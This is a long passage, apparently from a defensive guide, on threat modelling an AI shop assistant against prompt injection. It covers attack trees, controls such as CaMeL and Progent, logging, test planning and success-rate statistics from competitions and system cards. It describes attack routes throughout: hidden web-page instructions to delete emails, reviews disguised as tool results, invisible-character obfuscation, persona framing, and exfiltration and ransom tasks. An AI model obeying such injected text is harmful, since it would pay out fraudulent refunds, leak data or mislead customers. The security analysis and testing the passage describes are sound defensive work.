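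AWS's own examples vary in how specific they are. The step about bypassing system-prompt guardrails is fairly vague, since it gives neither a mechanism nor a route. "Embed a vulnerable agent with access to the model" is vaguer still, because it doesn't explain how the agent gets there or what is wrong with it. The third example, a web page whose hidden text tells the model to disregard the user and delete the user's emails with a plugin, is much more useful because a developer can see that the plugin shouldn't delete emails without confirmation. However, it doesn't fit either of the threat statements it is meant to illustrate, which are about patients' health data.

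At company A, the risk-last team reported 27 threats, but the researchers could not assess 15 of them because the team had given neither a realistic attack scenario nor a specific weakness. One entry read "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked." The team had agreed that a phone could be hacked without discussing how. The risk-first team described the same threat as the collection of certain data that would give someone access without being connected, and had discussed how the data could be collected. Thirteen of the 15 unclear threats were low priority, so the vagueness mostly did little harm, but one of the 15 matched a threat that the risk-first team had correctly rated high priority.

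### When to draw an attack tree

An attack tree shows which attack steps depend on each other, which a list doesn't. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and the branches below it show what has to happen for the attack to succeed. Branches joined by AND must all happen, while any one of the branches joined by OR is enough.

Schneider gives the example of an attacker who wants a developer's credentials in order to publish code with a back door in it. Four things have to happen:

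- The developer installs a malicious tool server.
- Hidden instructions reach the developer's AI agent, either in a tool's description or through a change to a tool after the developer has approved it.
- The server can reach the stored credentials.
- The agent can send data to an address the attacker controls.

The tree shows that preventing any one of the four conditions stops the attack, whereas a flat list of attack steps would look like five separate ways to succeed. The tree also shows that checking tool descriptions at installation doesn't prevent the second condition, because the attacker can change the tool later.

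Schneider considers a single "prompt injection" line in a threat model only a starting point, and wants teams to break it down into the ways an injection can spread through an agent's planning, tools, memory and messages to other agents. But he recommends attack trees only for the highest-risk scenarios, much as AWS does with attack steps. He warns that a vague goal such as "attacker compromises the agent" produces a vague tree, and suggests writing the goal as a sentence with an attacker, an aim and an impact. An AWS threat statement already contains all three, so a team can put it at the top of the tree.

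Nagaraja and Bahsi make a more formal case for trees. For their healthcare assistant, they drew one for each of three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records and blocking access to them. They divided each path into the preconditions that give an attacker a way in and the execution step that follows. Each step has an exploitability score $E$, taken from known software flaws of a similar kind, with higher scores for easier attacks. If $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ are alternative ways in and $V$ is the execution step, the path's score is

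$$E_{\text{path}} = \min\left(\max_i E(p_i),\; E(V)\right)$$

The maximum reflects an attacker's freedom to choose the easiest way in, and the minimum makes the whole path as hard as its harder stage. For prompt injection there were five ways in, including a hijacked computer (3.89), a hijacked user account (2.84) and a malicious user (2.84). The injection itself also scored 3.89, and so did the path. By this formula, strengthening the defences against hijacked computers alone would lower the path's score only to 2.84, because the attacker could use an account instead. Nagaraja and Bahsi report larger effects from broader measures:

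| What the defender makes harder | Path score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.89 |
| The injection step only | 2.22 |
| Every way in | 1.62 |
| Both | 1.62 |

A second layer of defence can still be useful, despite the scores in the last two rows. A path takes the score of its harder stage, so strengthening the easier stage doesn't change the score until it becomes the harder one. If each stage has its own chance of failing, the chances multiply and both layers help. The scores are also estimates by analogy, which Nagaraja and Bahsi didn't check by attacking a real assistant. On the shop's public website, anyone with a browser could be the "malicious user", so there is little point in hardening the other four ways in unless the shop also limits what an injection can do.

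Nagaraja and Bahsi find that many attacks share a few dominant paths and choke points, where one control can block several attacks. This finding supports using a short list of attack steps, but they reached it by drawing the full attack trees. A team that starts with a short list might not notice that two steps share a choke point, or that a control blocks only one of two branches.

An attack tree records an analysis but, as Shostack points out, doesn't help anyone find another route to the same goal. Schneider cites a 2024 study by Broccia and colleagues in which users understood attack-defence trees and found them useful, but that doesn't show that the trees help people find more threats. The shop could use a plain list for most threats and draw a small tree when an attack needs several things to go wrong together. The refund threat is simple enough for a list, but an assistant that can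 read private messages, browse the web and send email probably needs a tree.

### What automated threat modelling changes

Software can now draft much of a threat model. AWS (2026) announced in June that its Security Agent can read an application's design documents or source code and produce STRIDE threats with recommended mitigations. The feature is in public preview, and developers can use it from coding tools such as Claude Code.

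*ThreatForest* (2026) describes a system that writes attack trees. Several AI agents analyse the code, propose threats, build an attack tree for each one, and match its steps to a catalogue of known techniques and to mitigations. Fixed checks verify the output between stages, and a person has to validate it at three points. According to the paper, earlier systems based on language models typically stopped at a list of threats.

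These tools weaken one argument for short lists, that attack steps take a long time to write. The ThreatForest paper cites industry surveys in which organisations skip threat modelling or do it only for their most critical systems, and an automatic draft would be better than nothing. But somebody still has to build the controls and run the tests, so the stopping rule becomes more useful when a program can write 2,205 attack steps. The shop could let the tool generate any number of steps and keep only those that need a new control or test.

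The drafts also need checking. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats to 5G networks into STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. The test covered only one narrow task in one field, so it doesn't show how well the AWS tool or ThreatForest would do on the shop's assistant. Still, choosing a STRIDE category is one of the easier parts of threat modelling. Deciding whether a leaked address matters more than a lost sale is harder, because it requires knowledge of the business that may not appear in the code.

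An automated threat modeller may also need its own threat model. If it reads source code that strangers can contribute to, an attacker can inject a prompt through a code comment. A successful injection might cause the tool to omit the threat that the attacker plans to use.

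## Matching controls to attack steps

The shop has to decide what to do about each attack step on its short list. A preventive control blocks a step, and a detective control reveals that somebody has tried it. Each step should have at least one control of each kind, because preventive controls sometimes fail, and without a detective control the shop might not learn of a failure until it notices missing money.

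In its guidance on developing agents, AWS uses "preventive controls" only for rules that prohibit an operation unless there are additional safeguards, and calls limits on what an agent's request can do "downstream system controls". In a threat model, both count as preventive because both can stop an attack before it does harm.

The shop might list the order system's purchase check, which looks for a purchase that the shop hasn't yet refunded, and its refund block, which rejects refund requests while product reviews are in the model's input.

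| Attack step | Preventive controls | Detective control |
|---|---|---|
| Invent an emergency in the chat so that the assistant grants a refund | Purchase check | Alert when the order system rejects several requests from one account |
| Put a refund instruction in a product review | Purchase check, refund block | Alert when the refund block stops a request |
| Format the review as a tool result | Purchase check, refund block, removal of counterfeit labels | Record of each label removed and who posted it |
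| Write the review's instruction in French | Purchase check, refund block | Record of reviews in unexpected languages |
| Ask for another customer's order | Lookup tool that returns only the logged-in customer's orders | Alert when the tool refuses a lookup |

When deciding which control to fund first, it helps to count the serious threats that depend on each control as well as the steps it appears in. The purchase check appears in four of the five rows, but all four belong to the refund threat, which the shop could have split into eight rows or merged into two. The restriction on the lookup tool appears only once, yet nothing else in the table protects customers' data.

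Detective controls also recur in the table. A log that records every tool call and the sources of the text in the model's input at the time would support most of the alerts. The alerts also need to arrive in time for someone to act on them. If refunds leave the shop's account immediately, an alert the next morning comes too late to stop them, so the shop might hold unusual refunds for a day.

Two controls on the same step should ideally fail for different reasons. The same clever wording may get past both a rule in the system prompt and a second model that screens messages. It probably won't get past both a rule and a purchase check, because the purchase check doesn't process the wording.

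### Making the model harder to persuade

Some controls try to stop the model from obeying injected text, while others limit the damage if it does. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) call these in-band and out-of-band defences in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. In the earlier formula for expected loss, $N \cdot r \cdot c \cdot a \cdot L$, training the model or marking untrusted text lowers $c$, the chance that the model complies. A filter that removes injected text lowers $r$, the chance that it reaches the model. Permissions and human approval lower $a$, the chance that the application can carry out the action, or $L$, the loss when it does.

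Damianakis and Psounis pair each of their six mechanisms with the controls that target it. The last column applies their pairings to the shop:

| Mechanism | Controls that target it | What the shop could do |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | Training on the ranking of instructions; detection of drift away from the user's task | Flag tool requests unrelated to the customer's question |
| Structural spoofing | Delimiters and marks around untrusted text; separate channels for instructions and data | Remove imitation labels and mark where each review starts and stops |
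| Obfuscation | Decoding text before checking it; filters for encoded or improbable strings | Strip invisible characters before running any other filter |
| Social engineering | Training against persuasion; verifying authority outside the prompt | Look up whether an account belongs to a manager |
| Scenario framing | Training that keeps rules in force in any role or fiction; limits on personas | Allow no personas, since a shop assistant needs none |
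| Output coercion | Classifiers on the reply; limits on who can write its opening words; checks on its format | Check replies for rivals' names before customers see them |

These pairings are based on how each mechanism works, so they are a better guide to what to try than to how much protection to expect. A shop that rents its model can't do the training in the table and can influence it mainly through its choice of vendor. It can do the marking itself, but the marks only help if they affect how the model treats the text. Looking up a manager's account belongs with the limits on what a persuaded model can do, because the answer comes from the staff records, however persuasive the customer is.

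A vendor's test score may cover only part of this table. Damianakis and Psounis looked at four common benchmarks for agent defences, including AgentDojo, which plants injections in the material an agent reads during ordinary office tasks. Each covers two to four mechanisms, and none covers scenario framing. A control could score perfectly on all four and still fail when a customer turns the conversation into a game.

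### How these controls hold up against an adaptive attacker

An adaptive attacker revises the attack text based on how a defence responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that such attackers could bypass twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Success rates were above 90% for most defences, although most of the original papers reported rates near zero.

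Results from 2026 mostly agree, though some of the numbers are smaller. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on existing defences. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the best attack's success rate, averaged over the defences, rose from 21.7% with fixed texts to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed texts let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. *PIArena* (2026) reports that defences which work on one benchmark often fail on others.

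A low success rate under adaptive attack can also mean that the attack was poor. *RAISED* (2026) presents a new method for training models to resist injections and claims robustness only against fixed texts. Its researchers also tried an adaptive attack, but the attacking program received no useful signal about which texts were closer to succeeding, so it couldn't improve them. They rightly did not count its failure as evidence for their defence. A buyer should look for similar candour from anyone selling a filter.

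Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that the strongest recent models now resist nearly all of the older tests. They also report that, without outside protections, a more capable automated attacker can still reliably get these models to follow instructions in tool output.

Persistence also helps the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks, where an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. These figures support using detective controls, since a shop that notices the first few failures can block the account before the attacker makes many more attempts. Detection works less well for reviews, because an attacker can refine them against a copy of the same model, where the shop can't see the attempts.

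*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest comparison between protecting the model and checking its output. An automated attacker ran more than 20,000 attacks to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in the application's code, which inspected each reply before the user received it, prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks. In a separate comparison of three models with their default safety settings, GPT-5.4 leaked all its secrets within ten rounds, despite scoring high in McCauley and colleagues' fixed tests.

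The output filter's task was relatively easy because code can search for a known secret. A recommendation of a rival shop can be worded in many ways, so a filter for that would probably work less well.

### Limiting what a persuaded model can do

The simplest limit is least privilege. If the assistant has no tool for changing prices, no review can make it change them. Next come permission checks in code, such as the purchase check. These should run at every request, since a permission granted at startup may no longer be appropriate an hour later. AWS also recommends extra authentication or a chain of approvals for high-risk operations. However, it warns that very detailed permissions can lead to mistakes and workarounds, so the shop should have only a few kinds of refund permission.

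Human approval works only if the person sees what will happen. A model that has followed injected text might also describe the refund misleadingly. It would be safer for code to build the approval screen directly from the refund request, showing the amount, the order and the recipient.

The remaining control is to separate untrusted content from powerful tools. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to do this. In the simplest one, the model only chooses from a list of predefined actions and never sees their results. A customer could ask to track a parcel in their own words, and the model would select the tracking page. Text injected into the tracking data couldn't affect the model, but the model also couldn't answer questions about that data.

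The dual-LLM pattern is more flexible. It is also the basis of CaMeL, one of the best-known designs of this type. Suppose a shop employee asks the assistant to read a supplier's latest email and answer it using the shop's order notes, which include the prices that other suppliers charge. The pattern works like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and nothing from outside. It writes a plan: fetch the email, fetch the notes, get a draft reply, send the draft to the supplier.
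2. Ordinary code carries out the plan. It fetches the email and the notes without showing them to the planning model.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads both and writes the draft.
4. The code tags the draft with its sources and with who may see them.
5. Before sending, a check in code compares the tags with the recipient. The notes are internal and the supplier is an outsider, so the check stops the message.

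An instruction in the supplier's email can't trigger a payment, because the plan has no payment step and the second model can't add one. But the email can still influence the draft. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a case in which the second model quotes private notes in its reply and the plan sends them. Steps 4 and 5, which CaMeL-style designs add to the basic pattern, prevent this.

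Even the tags can miss a leak. Suppose the plan sends one of two standard messages, depending on whether the second model answers yes or no. Injected text could get the model to answer yes if the notes contain a certain fact and no otherwise. Both messages have harmless tags because neither includes anything private, but the supplier can tell from the message it receives whether the notes contain that fact. To prevent this, the tags would have to track the plan's decisions as well as its data.

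The example also shows why these designs complete fewer tasks. The check in step 5 would block a harmless reply too, because the tag records only that the draft used the notes, not whether it reveals anything important. The shop could have the plan fetch only the delivery date and mark it as suitable for suppliers, but someone has to anticipate that need. If the employee asks the assistant to do whatever the email says, the planning model can't write a useful plan without reading the email.

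The pattern doesn't help with direct injection, because the planning model reads the user's message. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* makes the same point about all designs that plan before executing, and notes that injected text can still alter the inputs to the planned calls. If the plan includes a refund, the amount should therefore come from the order system, not from a model's reading of an email. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes another safeguard, checking the whole plan against fixed rules before any of it runs.

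### The cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, which would raise the shop's bill considerably.

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by how trustworthy it is and keeps untrusted data in variables, so the planning model can refer to the data without reading it. Progent checks every tool call against a set of rules, and developers can add it to an existing agent without rebuilding the agent. Narisetty and colleagues report that Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that RTBAS, which combines data labels with a screening model, reduced usefulness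 by about 2%.

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, so they have the same weakness as the early results for filters and training. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they adapted to Progent reached only 2.6%. They present this as limited evidence because they used a single handwritten attack and a weak model. A check in code seems harder to get round than a classifier, because rephrasing a forbidden request doesn't make it permitted. But an attacker can still look for harmful actions that the rules allow.

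*INFUSE* (2026) reports much less favourable results. It adapted the ideas behind CaMeL and Progent to agents that run commands, and neither adaptation clearly reduced successful attacks. In nine of the ten comparisons, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with no defence. The Progent version also cut completed tasks by 64–75% on three of the four models where this was measured, while the CaMeL version reduced them by less. The only added defence that measurably improved security was a specially trained model, Meta-SecAlign. That type of training was among the defences that looked strong against fixed attack texts but did much worse against adaptive ones.

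*INFUSE* limits its conclusion to these adaptations, which leave out much of the original systems. Still, its result suggests that a limit's effectiveness depends on its rules. A single command can do almost anything on a computer, so rules that allow useful commands and block harmful ones are hard to write. The shop's rules are easier to write because its assistant has a few narrow tools, and somebody who knows the business can specify exactly when each may run.

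### Whether to assume that the model will obey

If model-level controls can't give a guarantee, a team might reasonably leave prompt-level attack steps out of the threat model. It would assume that the attacker controls everything the model writes, and record only what the attacker could then do with the model's tools. This is a stronger version of David C's advice to design for the worst case. It would shorten the threat model and avoid arguments about whether a forged label is more likely to work than an invented emergency.

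In the formula for expected loss, the assumption amounts to setting $c = 1$, which leaves

$$\text{expected loss} = N \cdot r \cdot a \cdot L$$

The assumption works well for the refund threat. The purchase check makes $a$ small, a cap makes $L$ small, and the shop doesn't need to know how often the model complies. The assumption also leads to the right choice of permissions.

It doesn't work when the answer itself does the harm. Suppose a review gets the assistant to tell customers that a recalled kettle is safe. The assistant needs no tool or extra permission to reply, so $a$ is close to 1, and the loss could be a house fire. The shop can reduce the risk only by keeping the review out, making the model less likely to repeat the claim, or checking the reply. The code could attach a recall notice to any answer about that kettle, but the shop can't do this for every false statement a review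 might contain. The dual-LLM pattern has the same limit, since an injection can still make an answer wrong even if it can't add an action.

Permissions also help little where the shop wants the assistant to use its judgement. A customer who really bought a kettle would pass the purchase check, but might invent a fault and a sick relative to get a refund outside the usual period. If the shop lets the assistant make exceptions, the customer only has to persuade it to make one.

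Prompt-level steps are also useful for testing and monitoring. A tester can check the refund cap without the model by sending requests straight to the order system. But to test whether reviews can change the assistant's safety advice, the tester needs to know the attack's route and mechanism, and so does anyone writing an alert for suspicious reviews. If the threat model records only "the attacker controls the model", testers and people reading the logs won't know what to look for.

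It therefore makes sense to set permissions as though the model will obey anyone, then write prompt-level steps for the harm that remains. One such step may be enough when code has already reduced a threat to a tolerable loss, but a threat that consists of a harmful answer should have several.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, take a similar position in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced the guidance on 1 May.

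Its broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all. Several of its more specific recommendations bear on prompt injection:

- Give each agent the minimum privileges for its task, and verify its authority at every request.
- Use filters for injected text, which the agencies say can "partially mitigate" common risks.
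- Require human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, not the agent.
- Monitor the agent's tool calls, use of memory and decisions, as well as its inputs and outputs.
- Run agents where they can't write to the logs, and hold any request to delete a log until a person approves it.

One of the guidance's scenarios shows why the logs need protecting. A company gives an agent broad access so that it can install security updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply an update and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it, so the injection removes some of the evidence.

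The guidance doesn't rank its many recommendations or estimate how much each reduces the risk, so a small shop could put a lot of effort into the wrong ones. Many companies also go beyond its restriction to low-risk tasks with their coding agents and email assistants. The advice to increase autonomy gradually is probably the most practical for the shop. The assistant could start by preparing refunds for an employee to approve, then issue small ones itself if the records show few mistakes.

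### Logs that reveal an attempted injection

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, argue that developers should treat security failures in these applications as a normal operating condition and plan to detect them. They match types of attack to the records that could reveal them:

| Where the text arrives | What to record | Possible signs of an attempt |
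|---|---|---|
| User message | The original text | Commands to ignore earlier rules; imitations of the markers that separate parts of the input |
| Retrieved document | Its identifier, source, author, age, search rank and hash (a fingerprint that changes if the text changes) | An unexpected edit; a document that keeps appearing before rule violations or in answers to unrelated questions |
| Tool result | Its fields, data types, length and position in the input | A sentence where there should be a yes or no; oversized text; commands where there should be data |
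| Image or file | Its description and any words extracted from it | Instructions in the description; words that don't match the picture |
| Any route | The text before and after standardising its characters, the number of invisible characters, and the ratio of tokens to characters | A large difference between the two versions; an unusually high count or ratio |

The last row addresses obfuscation. An instruction broken up with invisible characters looks ordinary on screen but produces many more tokens than normal text of the same length. For scenario framing, Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring how much a message differs in meaning from the application's usual traffic. A request to continue a spy novel would stand out in the shop's chat, but not in a writing assistant's.

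The table is based on a position paper, so it shows where to look for signs of an attack, but not how reliable each sign is. False alarms are likely to be the main difficulty. For example, a kettle review that says "ignore the instructions in the box and descale it monthly" is good advice, but a detector could mistake it for an injection. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages a day, and one of them is an injection. If a detector catches it but also flags 1% of the harmless messages, an employee would have to read about 100 false alarms for each real attempt, and would probably stop reading them within a week.

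Combining records reduces false alarms. If 2% of harmless conversations lead to a refund request, and these requests are unrelated to the false alarms, an alert that requires both suspicious text and a refund request would produce only about two false alarms a day. This alert would miss injections that change an answer without using a tool, so the shop should also review a sample of the other flagged conversations.

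The shop needs to be able to connect the text records, which mostly show attempts, to the tool records, which show whether an attempt had an effect. If each refund request is stored with the identifiers of the reviews in the model's input, an employee who finds a bad refund can identify the review behind the refund, remove it and search for other conversations that included it. These records will contain customers' messages and addresses, so they need their own access limits.

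## Testing attack steps and measuring success rates

Once the shop has matched controls to its attack steps, it needs to test whether the controls work. AWS uses its own threat models to set the scope of penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission, and to supply automated test cases that run as part of development. An attack step suits both kinds of test because a well-worded one already includes the route and the intended effect.

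### Turning an attack step into a test

The shop should run the test on a copy of the application with invented customers and a payment system that moves no real money. It should also agree the scope in writing with whoever does the testing. For the refund instruction disguised as a tool result, the plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attack step | Format a product review as a tool result so that the assistant requests a refund |
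| Objective | Get the order system to pay a refund that the shop does not owe |
| Delivery route | One review in the test database, which the assistant retrieves when a customer asks about the product |
| Access assumed | The attacker can post reviews and use the chat, but can't read the system prompt or the logs |
| Attempts | 300, each with a different text |
| Pass condition | The order system pays no such refund in any attempt |

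Whether a test passes depends on the order system's records, not the assistant's reply. An assistant can apologise for being unable to help after it has already sent the refund request, or announce a refund that the order system rejected. Rejected requests don't fail the test, but they are worth counting because they show how often the purchase check was the only thing preventing a loss.

Nasr and colleagues used a stricter definition of success in a competition for human attackers. The agent had to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, and the simulated environment checked both automatically. That definition suits an attack that has to go unnoticed, but the shop loses the same amount whether or not the customer also gets an answer. The shop should still run ordinary requests alongside the attacks, because an assistant that refuses everything would pass the refund test.

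When the reply itself does the harm, as with the recalled kettle, there is no payment record to check, so someone has to judge whether the reply would leave a customer believing the kettle is safe. Searching for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" is not enough, because a reply can contain both the phrase and the false claim.

### How many attempts to make

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

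$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If the success rate per attempt, $p$, is 2%, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that stops 98% of attacks is therefore not very reassuring on a public website, where attackers can easily try again.

Testers have the opposite problem. They make $n$ attempts, see no successes and want to know how large $p$ could still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

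$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean attempts are still consistent with a success rate of 1%, and at that rate an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. To show with the same confidence that 100 attempts give an attacker at most a 5% chance, the shop would need almost 6,000 clean attempts. A program could run that many, but a human tester probably couldn't.

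Reducing $k$ may be easier. If the shop blocks an account after five suspicious messages, then at $p = 1\%$ the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 4.9%. This works only if the attacker can't easily open new accounts.

### Why real attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. Neither assumption is realistic for prompt injection.

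Some texts never work on a particular model, however often the attacker repeats them. Suppose half of an attacker's texts work 4% of the time and the other half never do, for an average of 2%. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has a 49% chance of at least one success, whereas a 2% chance on every attempt would give 87%. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar shortfall. Their 4.7% success rate for one attempt would imply 99% for 100 attempts, but the security company Gray Swan measured 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

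Repetition also makes a clean test less informative. Suppose the testers run 30 texts ten times each, and every text either always works or never does. They have effectively made only 30 attempts, so the upper bound on the chance that a new text works is 10%, not 1%. This is why the plan above specifies 300 different texts. Even then, the bound applies only to texts like the ones the testers wrote.

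The formula can also underestimate the chance of success over a long series of attempts, because an attacker who can see why one attempt failed will usually write a better one next.

### Attacks adapted to one model

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, measured how much adaptation matters. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, whose four simulated environments cover office work, travel, Slack and banking.

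The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this particular model, and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need detailed knowledge of the target application.

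Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% success rate is not a forecast for a 2026 model. The increase from 11% is still instructive because it came from changing the attacks, not the model.

CAISI also separately tested five requests that injected text might contain, ranging from sending a harmless email to emailing the user's five largest files to a stranger, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57%, rising to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost never all fail, so some requests must have been much harder than others.

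The average also didn't show differences in harm. Running a malicious program often succeeded and had severe consequences, while stealing a large amount of data succeeded less often but would still be serious. The shop should likewise report a rate for each attack step. Otherwise, a hundred failed attempts to promote a rival could make a few successful refund attacks look negligible.

### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

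Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition that Gray Swan hosted. The UK AI Security Institute and several model developers sponsored it, and employees of some of those developers are among the paper's authors. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios, for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They saw the agent's response to each attempt and could revise the text before submitting it for judging. The organisers hid the models' names to discourage favouritism.

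The participants found 8,648 successful attacks, including at least one against every model. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite its low average, Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, so an application could still resemble one of those scenarios.

The success rates depend on what the researchers counted as a success. In most scenarios, for an attack to count, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also write a final reply that hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and roughly half of those also met the conditions on the reply. A refund that the assistant openly mentions costs the shop as much as a hidden one, so the 16% is closer to the rate the shop would care about.

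The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. The successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. A vendor could honestly quote either figure, so a buyer should ask what counts as an attempt.

The competition was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Because participants also had to conceal their attacks, this seems fair only for attacks that have to stay hidden.

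The results also show how learning breaks the assumption that attempts are independent. For several models, successes came faster starting somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective strategy and were reusing it. One person's template produced 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models. An attacker like this might fail for days and then succeed repeatedly, a pattern that an average success rate per attempt doesn't capture.

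The researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus 4.5. If the shop tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones, it will probably get a good score that is very weak evidence that the model is secure.

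*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition that also included direct injection. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. On average, direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect ones 27.1%. The difference was larger for attacks that tried to trigger a forbidden action (4.2% against 36.8%). The models are old now, but the difference is a good reason to test reviews separately from chat messages.

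### What the developers' system cards report

A system card is a document in which a developer describes how it tested a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on attacks collected with Gray Swan. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses 1,810 attacks from two rounds of the competition held in 2026. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, according to TechFeed. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the main results from Anthropic's card, which appear below with OpenAI's:

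| Model | Whose system card | Success on one attempt (%) | Success within 15 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Muse Spark | Anthropic | – | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | – | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | – | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 8.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has a success rate of 20.0% in one card and 27.0% in the other, so the two tests are not equally hard. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Comparisons within each card are more reliable, and both show a large improvement over the previous model.

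The attacks in both sets are fixed. People adapted them to the models in the competitions, but nobody revised them after seeing how Astra or Opus 5 responded. CAISI's experience suggests that attacks written for these two models would succeed more often, but it doesn't show how much more often.

OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, a model it trained to find weaknesses in other models. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, and 99.99% of attempts by a user to override the system or developer instructions. The second test is the closest to the AWS attack step about bypassing system-prompt guardrails. For indirect injection, a 0.21% success rate would give an attacker with 100 independent attempts a 19% chance of at least one success. OpenAI also used this approach to train Astra, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with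 this kind of attacker. OpenAI kept some attackers out of training for its jailbreak tests, but it doesn't mention doing this for prompt injection.

For agents that browse the web, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder covered the result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If each scenario counts as one trial, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate in similar scenarios. A 2.3% rate would be very good, but it wouldn't solve the problem for an assistant that reads thousands of pages.

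Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it includes. It also warns that in some cases the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions.

The same model's resistance to prompt injection can vary widely between applications. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In an earlier test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, and the success rate against Opus 4.5 fell from 8.0% for the model alone to 1.4% with improved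 safeguards. A system card can help the shop choose a model, but the shop can learn how well its own assistant resists attacks only by testing it with its real tools and filters.

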